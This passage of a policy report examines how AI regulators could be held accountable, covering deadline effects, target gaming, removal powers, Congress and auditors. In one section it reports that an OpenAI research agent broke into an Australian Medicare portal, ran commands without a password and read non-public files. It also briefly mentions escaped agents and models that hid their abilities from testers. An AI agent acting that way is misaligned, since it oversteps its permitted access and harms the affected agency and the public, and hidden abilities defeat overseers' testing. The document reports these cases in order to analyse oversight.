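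Later research on drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, summarised by HealthDay, found 1.9 times as many safety problems among those approved near a deadline. It also found fewer problems among those the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that speed alone is not the cause. The FDA can probably finish easy cases early, while difficult ones are still open when the deadline arrives. Difficult drugs may cause more problems however long the review takes, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to haste.

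Carpenter and colleagues think that haste mainly harms the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and plan how to tell doctors about the risks. They accept that deadlines may do more good than harm, since patients get useful drugs sooner. But they explain that an agency might give deadlines too much weight because everyone can see at once when it misses one, and it may lose money, while a bad decision takes years to come to light. In the research on approvals from 2001 to 2010, the first safety problem typically appeared 4.2 years after approval, by which time an AI developer would have replaced its model several times.

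These findings matter for any regulator that politicians put on a timetable, as they have done with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a firm limit on the 30-day government reviews that the executive order of June 2026 introduced. After the limit, the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but it would put more pressure on reviewers than the FDA's deadlines did, because a drug whose deadline passes still cannot go on sale without approval. A testing team that found something worrying on day 28 would have two days to persuade officials to use that power. An overseer could check how many reviews finished in the last few days before the deadline and look at those most closely.

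### Gaming in the English health service

A regulator might also meet its targets by changing the figures, or by neglecting whatever the targets leave out. The best-known evidence comes from hospitals and ambulance services in England. From 2001 the government published a rating of up to three stars for each of them, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor results risked public embarrassment and losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet industrial planning.

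The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By March 2003, even the worst reached nearly 70%. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, between 10% and 22% of patients on waiting lists in March 2003 had been waiting over a year for hospital admission, while England reported almost none.

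Part of the improvement was an illusion. An official inspection found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

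It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures and many came from the organisations being assessed. Patient surveys provide a partial check. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients spent no more than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said that they had. The survey figure was 69% two years earlier, so patients' own reports also showed some improvement.

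An AI regulator would have similar opportunities to game its targets. Some ambulance services exploited uncertainty about when to start timing an emergency call. De Mooy points out that when OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it was unclear when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension and what would happen when they ran out. A regulator could always finish on time if it decided for itself when a company's submission was complete. It could also "act on" every incident report by sending a form letter, or raise its number of completed reviews by testing minor updates to models it already knew.

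Bevan and Hood describe subtler problems that can arise without dishonesty. Managers who expect next year's target to depend on this year's results have a reason not to do too well. A regulator that could safely finish reviews in 15 days might take 25 so that nobody would demand 15 the following year. A single standard for everyone avoids this but gives good performers no reason to exceed it. Ambulance services, for example, seem to have aimed for the required 75% of calls and no more.

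Even accurate figures can mislead if they cover too little. Bevan and Hood cite research that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care. They quote an older description of most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that a strange number should prompt an investigation but cannot replace one. Likewise, if a frontier AI regulator's average review time suddenly halved, an overseer should find out why before treating the change as an improvement.

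### Average effects of performance management

Neither drug reviews nor English hospitals need be typical. Gerrish (2016), in *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations*, combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies and found that the average system improved performance slightly. The effect was substantially larger in high-quality studies of systems that followed good management practices. Evidence on whether the systems work better as they get older was mixed. Paying public employees for results also seems to help only a little, according to the meta-analysis by George and van der Wal, in *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?*

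These averages are a reasonable argument for measuring performance carefully, but they may overstate the benefits where researchers had to rely on figures that managers had reason to manipulate. They may also be less relevant to AI. *Performance management and Public Service Improvement*, an evidence review from the Public Policy Institute for Wales, concludes that measures imposed on a whole field are the most effective kind if there are enough similar organisations to compare. England had about 600 health organisations with star ratings, whereas the US has one federal testing centre for frontier models, and its closest equivalents in London and Brussels have different powers and budgets. Comparing the three could still be useful if they all tested the same planted models.

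### What AI regulators publish about themselves

The main public bodies in this field have published more about AI models than about their own performance. The US centre, then called CAISI, released evaluations of models by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Anyone can check this work by downloading DeepSeek's models and repeating the tests, although the reports did not measure the centre's own performance.

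On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's summary of the story named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The evidence is the newspaper's reporting rather than a published order, but politicians from both parties have treated it as credible. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, asking them to allow publication as far as possible. In August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports. He also complained that the centre would not publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

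Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department had already removed other information in May, when it deleted without explanation a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

De Mooy would keep the technical findings classified but publish yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Officials would also have to announce promptly when a review led to a restriction, and give the reason. If they failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. The yearly figures would be easy to produce and would reveal very little to a hacker. They would not show whether the reviews were any good, but the government could give the results of planted tests to a closed committee. The US performance law already lets agencies put properly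 classified parts of their plans in a secret appendix.

The UK's AI Security Institute has been more open. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested, and it also disclosed that it had failed to identify the models that were hiding their abilities. The number of models tested measures how active the institute has been. It would be more useful to know how often its findings led a developer to change a model or delay its release, but the institute depends on developers' cooperation and may hesitate to embarrass them by publishing this.

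The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, so it has little performance to report yet. Article 112 of the AI Act requires it to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, including whether the Office has enough powers and resources, and to report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be assessing itself unless outside auditors examine the Office. It may also have few results to assess, because the expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will not be finished by then if they take as long as the one into X.

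## Control by presidents and ministers

When a regulator performs poorly, the person in the executive branch who acts is usually the president or a minister, who can replace the regulator's leaders, give them orders or move its work elsewhere. These tools take anywhere from minutes to months to use and leave very different records. The records matter because legislators, judges and voters can only examine the control they know about.

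### Five tools and the records they leave

Appointing a new leader is slow if the legislature must approve the choice. A nominee who needs the US Senate's consent often waits months, discloses financial interests, answers senators' questions and receives a recorded vote. Anyone who later suspects that the president wanted a lenient regulator can check what the nominee promised. The head of CAISSI, the federal testing centre, does not need the Senate's consent, so the Commerce Department can appoint one without a hearing.

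A dismissal can take effect within minutes, and a short email may be its only record. Ministers can also pressure people into resigning. In January 2025 the British government got Marcus Bokkerink to step down as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority because it thought the regulator was doing too little for economic growth. The public learned this reason only because ministers chose to give it. Bokkerink's interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business.

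Central review of draft rules is slower and, in principle, better documented. Under a 1993 executive order, a White House office can take 90 days, with extensions, to review an agency's most important rules. After publishing a rule, the agency is supposed to identify the changes the office requested, but GAO has found these records incomplete. Presidents long exempted independent commissions from this review, but President Trump ended most of the exemption in February 2025. The review covers rules, not test results, so it would leave no record of an attempt to change a finding about a particular model.

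A direct instruction is as fast as a dismissal and may leave no record. The public learned from a newspaper that officials had told the testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. The White House has kept its framework for reviewing models confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release it. British law requires more openness over interest rates. The Treasury can overrule the Bank of England in extreme circumstances, but it must put the order before Parliament, and no government has ever used the power.

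How easily a government can reorganise a regulator depends on who created it. A president generally needs Congress to abolish or merge an agency created by statute, but CAISI and the UK's institute have no such protection. In February 2025 a British minister renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or free speech. Parliament did not have to vote on the change. The EU's AI Office is better protected from national governments, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them. However, the Commission's president can require a commissioner to resign.

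### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress began protecting the heads of some American regulators from dismissal in 1887. Many later agencies followed the model of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 and which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and its statute lets the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner who disagreed with his policies.

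In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president. Officials who use that power are using the president's, he argued, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC uses executive power because it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them and sues in federal court.

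Roberts also appealed to accountability, quoting James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officials to the president and from the president to the public. If Congress breaks the chain, he argued, voters cannot tell whom to blame for a bad decision or whom to fire. He added that independent agencies do not escape politics, since officials free of the president tend to become more obedient to Congress. The political scientists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found some evidence for this in 1983, when they showed that the FTC's choice of cases had followed the views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it.

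Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Congress and many presidents had agreed to keep some work, including nuclear safety, at a distance from party politics. She thought an agency's other safeguards would fail without removal protection. A president can evade a requirement for members from both parties by firing one party's members, and can cut short a term that Congress meant to outlast an election. She admitted that neither side knew whether direct control would make agencies more responsive or more oppressive, and saw that uncertainty as a reason to leave the choice to Congress.

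The argument that voters can blame the president for a regulator's decisions is strongest when the president acts openly. If Trump publicly ordered a regulator to clear a model and criminals then used it to attack hospitals, voters would know who was responsible, but not if a White House aide had quietly asked for a milder test report. Even when voters know, each has only one vote to cast on everything a president does, and a president in a second term cannot stand again. But an insulated commission is also hard for voters to hold to account, because they cannot remove its members if it blocks a useful model for bad reasons.

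Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but pointed out an awkward result. Congress had given commissions broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers too.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an accusation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay in office while her case continued. She was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The Court also upheld the governors' removal protection, because the founders had kept the country's first national banks free of presidential control so that politics would not corrupt monetary policy. An AI regulator could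 cite the same danger of political interference, but it would have no similar institution from 1791 to cite as a precedent.

### What could still insulate an AI regulator

If Congress created a five-member commission to license frontier models, with seven-year terms and dismissal only for cause, the president could almost certainly still fire any member at will under *Slaughter*. The rest of the statute would probably survive, since the Supreme Court has usually struck out an invalid removal clause and left the agency's powers intact. The president would then control a licensing power that Congress had meant to be independent.

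A body that only tests models and reports on them might be easier to protect from presidential control. Roberts distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own work. A testing institute that advised Congress and had no power to give companies orders might qualify. Giving it power to demand access to models would be riskier, because Roberts counted the FTC's investigations of companies as part of its executive power.

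The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several options Congress still has for a regulator with binding powers. These include Senate confirmation, procedural rules, quorums and supermajority votes. The table adds career staff and outside auditors, and outlines how a president might get round each.

| Safeguard | What it could do for an AI regulator | How a president might get round it |
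|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Expose a nominee's views and conflicts of interest | Leave the post to an acting official for a time |
| Quorum (a minimum number of members present) | Stop one loyal member from deciding alone | Fire members so that the regulator cannot act |
| Supermajority vote | Require agreement from the other party | Fire the other party's members, unless the law counts empty seats |
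| Fixed procedure | Make leaders record test results before they decide | Appoint leaders who follow the procedure but give the results little weight |
| Career staff | Let testers report bad news without losing their jobs | Reclassify their posts or move their work |
| Outside auditors | Produce a second set of results that officials do not control | Deny them access, or stop paying them |

A quorum rule can let a president stop a commission from acting by firing its members. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had fired a member, leaving it without a quorum. The effect on an AI regulator would depend on whether companies needed a licence before releasing a model. If they did, losing the quorum would block every release. If they could release models unless the commission objected, a president could prevent any objection by firing three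 commissioners.

Civil service rules are also less secure than they were. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that *Slaughter* does not decide whether Congress can protect career staff and lower-ranking officers, but leaves room to argue that it cannot. In February 2026 the administration finalised a rule that would make it easier to dismiss career officials in jobs that influence policy, a group it put at about 50,000 people. Staff who only run tests have a good argument that the rule doesn't cover them, but it may well cover those who recommend whether to release a model.

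A fixed procedure is probably the most dependable safeguard, because courts can enforce it without protecting anybody's job. Congress could require the testing staff to sign their findings, put them in the official record and send them to a closed committee before the regulator's leaders decide. The president could still fire a leader who refused to clear a dangerous model, but the replacement would have to explain clearing the model despite the staff's findings, and a judge could ask whether the explanation made sense. This safeguard would be useless if nobody had standing to sue, which could easily happen when a regulator is too lenient.

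### Evidence on political control and insulation

Political appointees change what agencies do. The standard study, *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991) by B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman, tracked outputs such as inspections and enforcement actions at seven US regulators during the late Carter and early Reagan administrations. It tested whether these outputs shifted after new appointments, budget changes, new laws, hearings in Congress or reorganisations. All seven agencies responded to some form of political control. Appointments mattered most, and in five of the seven agencies, outputs shifted immediately after the leadership changed.

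The seven agencies studied included the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members had removal protection at the time. A president who could choose the chair and fill vacancies evidently had a good deal of influence without firing anyone. *Slaughter* may therefore affect the direction of an agency's policy less than it affects how quickly a president can change that policy and whether a dissenting member remains to object in public. However, the study covers only one change of president, and Reagan wanted an unusually sharp change of direction. It measured how much the agencies did, not whether they made good decisions.

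Staff sometimes resist political control. In a 1988 study of clean air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, Wood found that a committed agency with enough resources could move its outputs in the opposite direction from what its political leaders wanted. That may reassure people who share the staff's goals, but it is what worried the majority in *Slaughter*.

The best-known evidence for insulating officials from politicians comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that developed countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without clearly slower growth. Critics have suggested that countries which dislike inflation choose both independence and low inflation, so independence may not be the cause. There is less evidence on regulators. Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty compared competition authorities in rich countries in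 a 2018 paper and found that those with more formal independence from politicians received better ratings for quality. Formal accountability to politicians made no significant difference. David Lewis found in 2007 that federal programmes under career managers were rated higher by the White House budget office than those under political appointees.

These studies support some distance between politicians and technical staff, but an AI regulator's results are much harder to check than a central bank's. Inflation figures come out every month, whereas it could take centuries to find out whether an AI regulator had halved the risk of a catastrophe. Voters who cannot judge a regulator by its results have more reason to want someone in charge whom they can remove, and more reason to want honest test findings, which may be their only early warning.

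### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, resembles a future AI licensing agency more closely than most regulators do. It regulates a small industry, makes highly technical decisions and tries to prevent very rare accidents. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up an agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The commission has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

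On 23 May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to speed up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complaining that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order required the commission to decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. These deadlines run from the first required step and should be extended only for delays that the applicant causes. The commission must also cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, so a slow review would cost it money. The order gave it 18 months to rewrite nearly all its rules.

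Three weeks later Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, learned by email that he had been fired. His term ran until 2029. The email gave no reason, but a White House spokesperson later said that organisations work better when their leaders all row in the same direction. In July E&E News reported that a member of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had told the commission's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. In September another Democratic commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told senators that the administration could fire him on any given day.

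The executive order is the most accountable of these forms of political control. Anyone can read it, the deadlines are clear, and voters who dislike the results know that Trump is responsible. The new rules still have to go through public comment, and opponents can challenge them in court. Hanson's dismissal left almost nothing to examine, and the remark about rubber stamps became public only because people talked to a reporter. But these less visible acts could influence a safety review just as much as the deadlines. For example, a commissioner with doubts about a reactor now knows that Hanson was dismissed but doesn't know why.

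Reviews have become faster. The commission's staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27 or so, and the commissioners approved construction in March 2026. The order may not be the only reason, because Congress had already told the commission to work faster in a 2024 law. The commission also approved NuScale's small reactor only six days after Trump signed the order, so that review must have been almost complete. There is no public evidence that the commission has approved an unsafe design, but a mistake might not show for decades. Supporters of the order can fairly say that delay also does harm, since coal and gas plants pollute the air while a reactor waits for its licence.

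Trump could not abolish the commission's advisory committee of outside experts, who review reactor safety, because Congress had required it by law. His order instead told the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. An AI statute that required independent experts to review every dangerous model would be harder to weaken in this way than one that only set up a panel.

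### Control without a statute

CAISSI has none of the nuclear commission's legal protection. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, and gave it its present name this autumn. Neither change required a vote in Congress.

The government changed the centre's leadership just as easily. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Khanna wrote that the department ousted him after four days. According to the *Washington Post*, as summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials removed Burns once the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then suing the government. A Commerce official gave a less specific explanation in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin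 Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, saying that the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still joining.

The White House could reasonably worry about Burns, a former Anthropic employee, testing models from Anthropic and its rivals. It could also have been punishing a company it disliked. A confirmation hearing would have made officials discuss the conflict of interest in public, and senators could have asked whether Burns would stay out of decisions about Anthropic.

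Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over instead and left after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the departure abrupt, but a department official quoted in Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) indicated that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since.

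The administration has used even less formal means to control the companies. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of checks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026): controls on models during training and use, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside review, and oversight by the company's board. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and praised the companies' "self-policing".

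Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is one of its other leaders. The force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, and before *Slaughter* it would have been much stranger for the head of an independent commission to help run such a group. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to advise Trump, and that its charter raises the possibility of legally requiring companies to report security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised the plan.

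In October nothing public gave the force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. By December the administration was setting deadlines. Besides hiring outside auditors, the companies agreed to form their internal teams by the end of the year, and Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps came a little over two months after the signing, much faster than Congress or a regulator could normally impose similar duties. That speed is an advantage when models change every few months.

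A company that missed a deadline would apparently break no law, but it might still be unwise to miss one, because the same administration can refuse to buy its models and in June used export controls to stop two of Anthropic's. The companies may therefore treat the accord as compulsory, but they could not challenge it in court as they could a rule. Trump signed it himself, so voters will know whom to blame if it fails. It will be harder to tell whether it has failed, because the evidence will come mostly from auditors the companies hire.

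## Oversight by legislatures and auditors

A president or minister can steer a regulator with a private phone call. Legislatures have the best chance of finding out, because they can demand documents, question officials under oath and send in auditors. They can also cut off a regulator's funding. But somebody in the legislature has to want to use these powers and know what to ask about.

### What Congress can do after passing a law

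Congress decides each year how much most agencies may spend and can attach conditions. For six years in a row, starting in 1995, it used spending laws to stop the Transportation Department from tightening fuel economy standards. Congress could block an AI regulator's hacking threshold in the same way, without repealing it.

Legislatures find it harder to make an administration spend money than to stop it from spending. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who is likely to chair the House Science Committee from January, accuses agencies of withholding funds that Congress told them to spend. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* reports that she wants laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent". Her committee oversees CAISI's parent institute. A law that set aside a stated sum for testing models would be harder to evade than one that gave the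 whole institute a lump sum.

Committees can also hold hearings, and a chair can usually issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. According to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), the chairs of the House Oversight and Judiciary committees need only consult the senior member from the other party before issuing one. The minority party has no such power. In August, 19 House members wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking him to schedule hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic about the companies' escaped agents. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reported that Johnson's office did not respond to questions about the letter.

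An administration can refuse to obey a subpoena. Congress can then ask for a prosecution, but the prosecutors work for the president. Congress can also sue, but that is slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after a new president had taken office.

When a committee does get records, they can reveal a lot about individual decisions. In November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published export licensing records from the Commerce Department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped as of May.

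Senators have extra influence because they can delay a nominee until an agency answers their questions. CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation, but the head of its parent institute does.

Congress can cancel a new rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996 by a simple majority in each house, but the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto. Cancellations mostly happen when a new president inherits a predecessor's rules. Congress cancelled one rule in the act's first 20 years and 16 in 2017 and 2018. After a cancellation, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law authorizing it. It is unclear how different a new rule must be, so if Congress cancelled the hacking threshold, the agency might struggle to set any other threshold.

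### Auditors

Members of Congress have little time to check an agency's work, so they rely on auditors such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO investigates at the request of committees and has a legal right to most agency records. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. By GAO's own count, agencies carry out 70% to 75% of its recommendations within four years.

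Inspectors general work inside the departments they audit. The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine CAISI. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem can report it to the head of the department, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general are easier to remove than the head of GAO. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. That September, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

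### Police patrols and fire alarms

In a 1984 paper, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, committees routinely inspect agencies. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to find out what an agency is doing and challenge it, then steps in when they complain. Many scholars in the early 1980s thought that Congress neglected oversight, because its committees seldom inspected agencies systematically. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had instead chosen to rely on fire alarms.

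McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer fire alarms, which rely on complaints, to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that nobody minds, and they can still miss the ones that voters care about. A complaint leads a legislator to an unhappy constituent, who may remember the legislator's help at the next election. The people complaining also do much of the work of finding the problem.

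McCubbins and Schwartz's argument was mainly about incentives. In his 1990 book *Keeping a Watchful Eye*, Joel Aberbach measured what committees did. Oversight took up about 8% of committee meeting days in the first half of 1961 and about 25% in the same months of 1983. Aberbach also interviewed senior committee staff and found that many of them actively looked for problems, for example by keeping in touch with contacts inside agencies. Congress was evidently doing more patrolling than McCubbins and Schwartz had suggested. But the figures for meeting days include hearings prompted by complaints, so they do not show how much of the increase came from patrols.

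*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) also takes from this research the point that overseers can discipline an agency only when somebody can detect and document what it did wrong. Companies can easily do this when an AI regulator delays their models, and they can also get a legislator's attention. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was visiting congressional leaders the day after Trump signed his June order on testing models.

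Some of the industry's leaders also spend heavily on elections. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* describes Leading the Future, a campaign group with $100 million whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group spent more than $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

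Supporters of tighter regulation campaign too. A group called Irreplaceable has just begun a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt frontier AI development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But even a well-funded group can't complain that a regulator cleared a dangerous model unless it knows the model is dangerous. The people who know mostly work for the developer or the regulator. They can sometimes warn the public, but usually at some risk to their careers. In September a departing Anthropic researcher's public warning prompted a flurry of proposals in Congress.

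Patrols are also more practical here than in most fields. McCubbins and Schwartz worried that inspectors could examine only a small sample of an agency's decisions. A frontier AI regulator would probably make so few major decisions that GAO could review every one.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody in Australia knew for almost three months. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent turned to a portal with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It ran commands on the portal's server without a password and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

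The dates below come mostly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team finds the breach while reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
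| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | The public finds out |

The agency could not report the breach because its own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent the weeks after discovering the breach "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models, apparently without mentioning this case. OpenAI has a slower process for cases that affect other organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to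 email agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, Reuters reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Australia had no AI regulator at the time, but one that relied on complaints would have known no more than Services Australia did. If a parliamentary committee had asked such a regulator in July about rogue agents on government websites, it could truthfully have said that it knew of none.

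Australia's national audit office, ANAO, had already found weaknesses in how Services Australia managed cyber incidents. It rated the agency's arrangements only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. ANAO made recommendations in 2024, and the agency accepted ten of them. Two years later, the agency's staff were still checking the inbox for security tips only once a day. Following the audit perfectly might not have prevented the breach, but the audit gave parliament a reason to keep asking about the agency's security before anything went wrong.

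Parliament learned much more once the breach was public. Senator Fatima Payman requested the emails and text messages, and a minister released them on 23 November. The Point (2025) explains that either house can order the government to produce documents. But ministers sometimes refuse, as when Payman sought documents about Australia's social media ban for children and the minister claimed "public interest immunity" because of pending court cases, according to iTnews' *Gov faces Senate wrath over social media ban secrecy*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) noted that the government also published 18 recommendations from its own review of the Medicare breach but withheld the findings.

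Australia's government now plans to create an AI safety regulator and require breaches like OpenAI's to be reported quickly, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The regulator could then learn of breaches that the victims had missed. Parliament would also need to see the reports to tell whether the regulator had ignored any.

### Overseeing a regulator whose evidence is secret

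An AI regulator cannot publish all its evidence, and Congress has dealt with a similar problem in overseeing intelligence agencies. After investigations in the 1970s exposed abuses by the CIA and FBI, the Senate and then the House set up permanent intelligence committees. By law, the agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed". The committees' staff have security clearances, and members read secret material in guarded rooms. The yearly bills that authorise intelligence spending come with a classified annex containing the secret amounts and instructions.

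An AI regulator could report in the same way. The public part could list the models the regulator had restricted and its general reasons, and the annex could describe the attacks that had worked on each model. A committee with technical staff who have security clearance could then check whether the evidence supported the reasons.

Oversight of intelligence agencies also shows the limits of this approach. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false but could not say so, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents that June. A senator who learned in secret that an AI regulator had cleared a dangerous model could be in the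 same position. One remedy would be to let the committee vote to publish a finding after giving the government a chance to object. The Senate's intelligence committee has a procedure like this but has been very reluctant to use it.

Agencies can also obstruct a committee that depends on them for evidence. The Senate committee took more than five years to investigate the CIA's interrogation programme and publish a summary. During that time, CIA employees improperly searched computers the committee's investigators were using.

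Dividing evidence between committees can also leave testimony unchecked. Three House committees were going to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December about how advanced chips had reached China. Republicans then dropped the Intelligence Committee, saying that it would hold a separate session on classified matters. Democrats replied that its chair had not formally requested one, according to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). The chair reasonably worried that secrets might come out in the unclassified interview. But if the second session never takes place, nobody will have questioned Huang by comparing his answers with the classified evidence.

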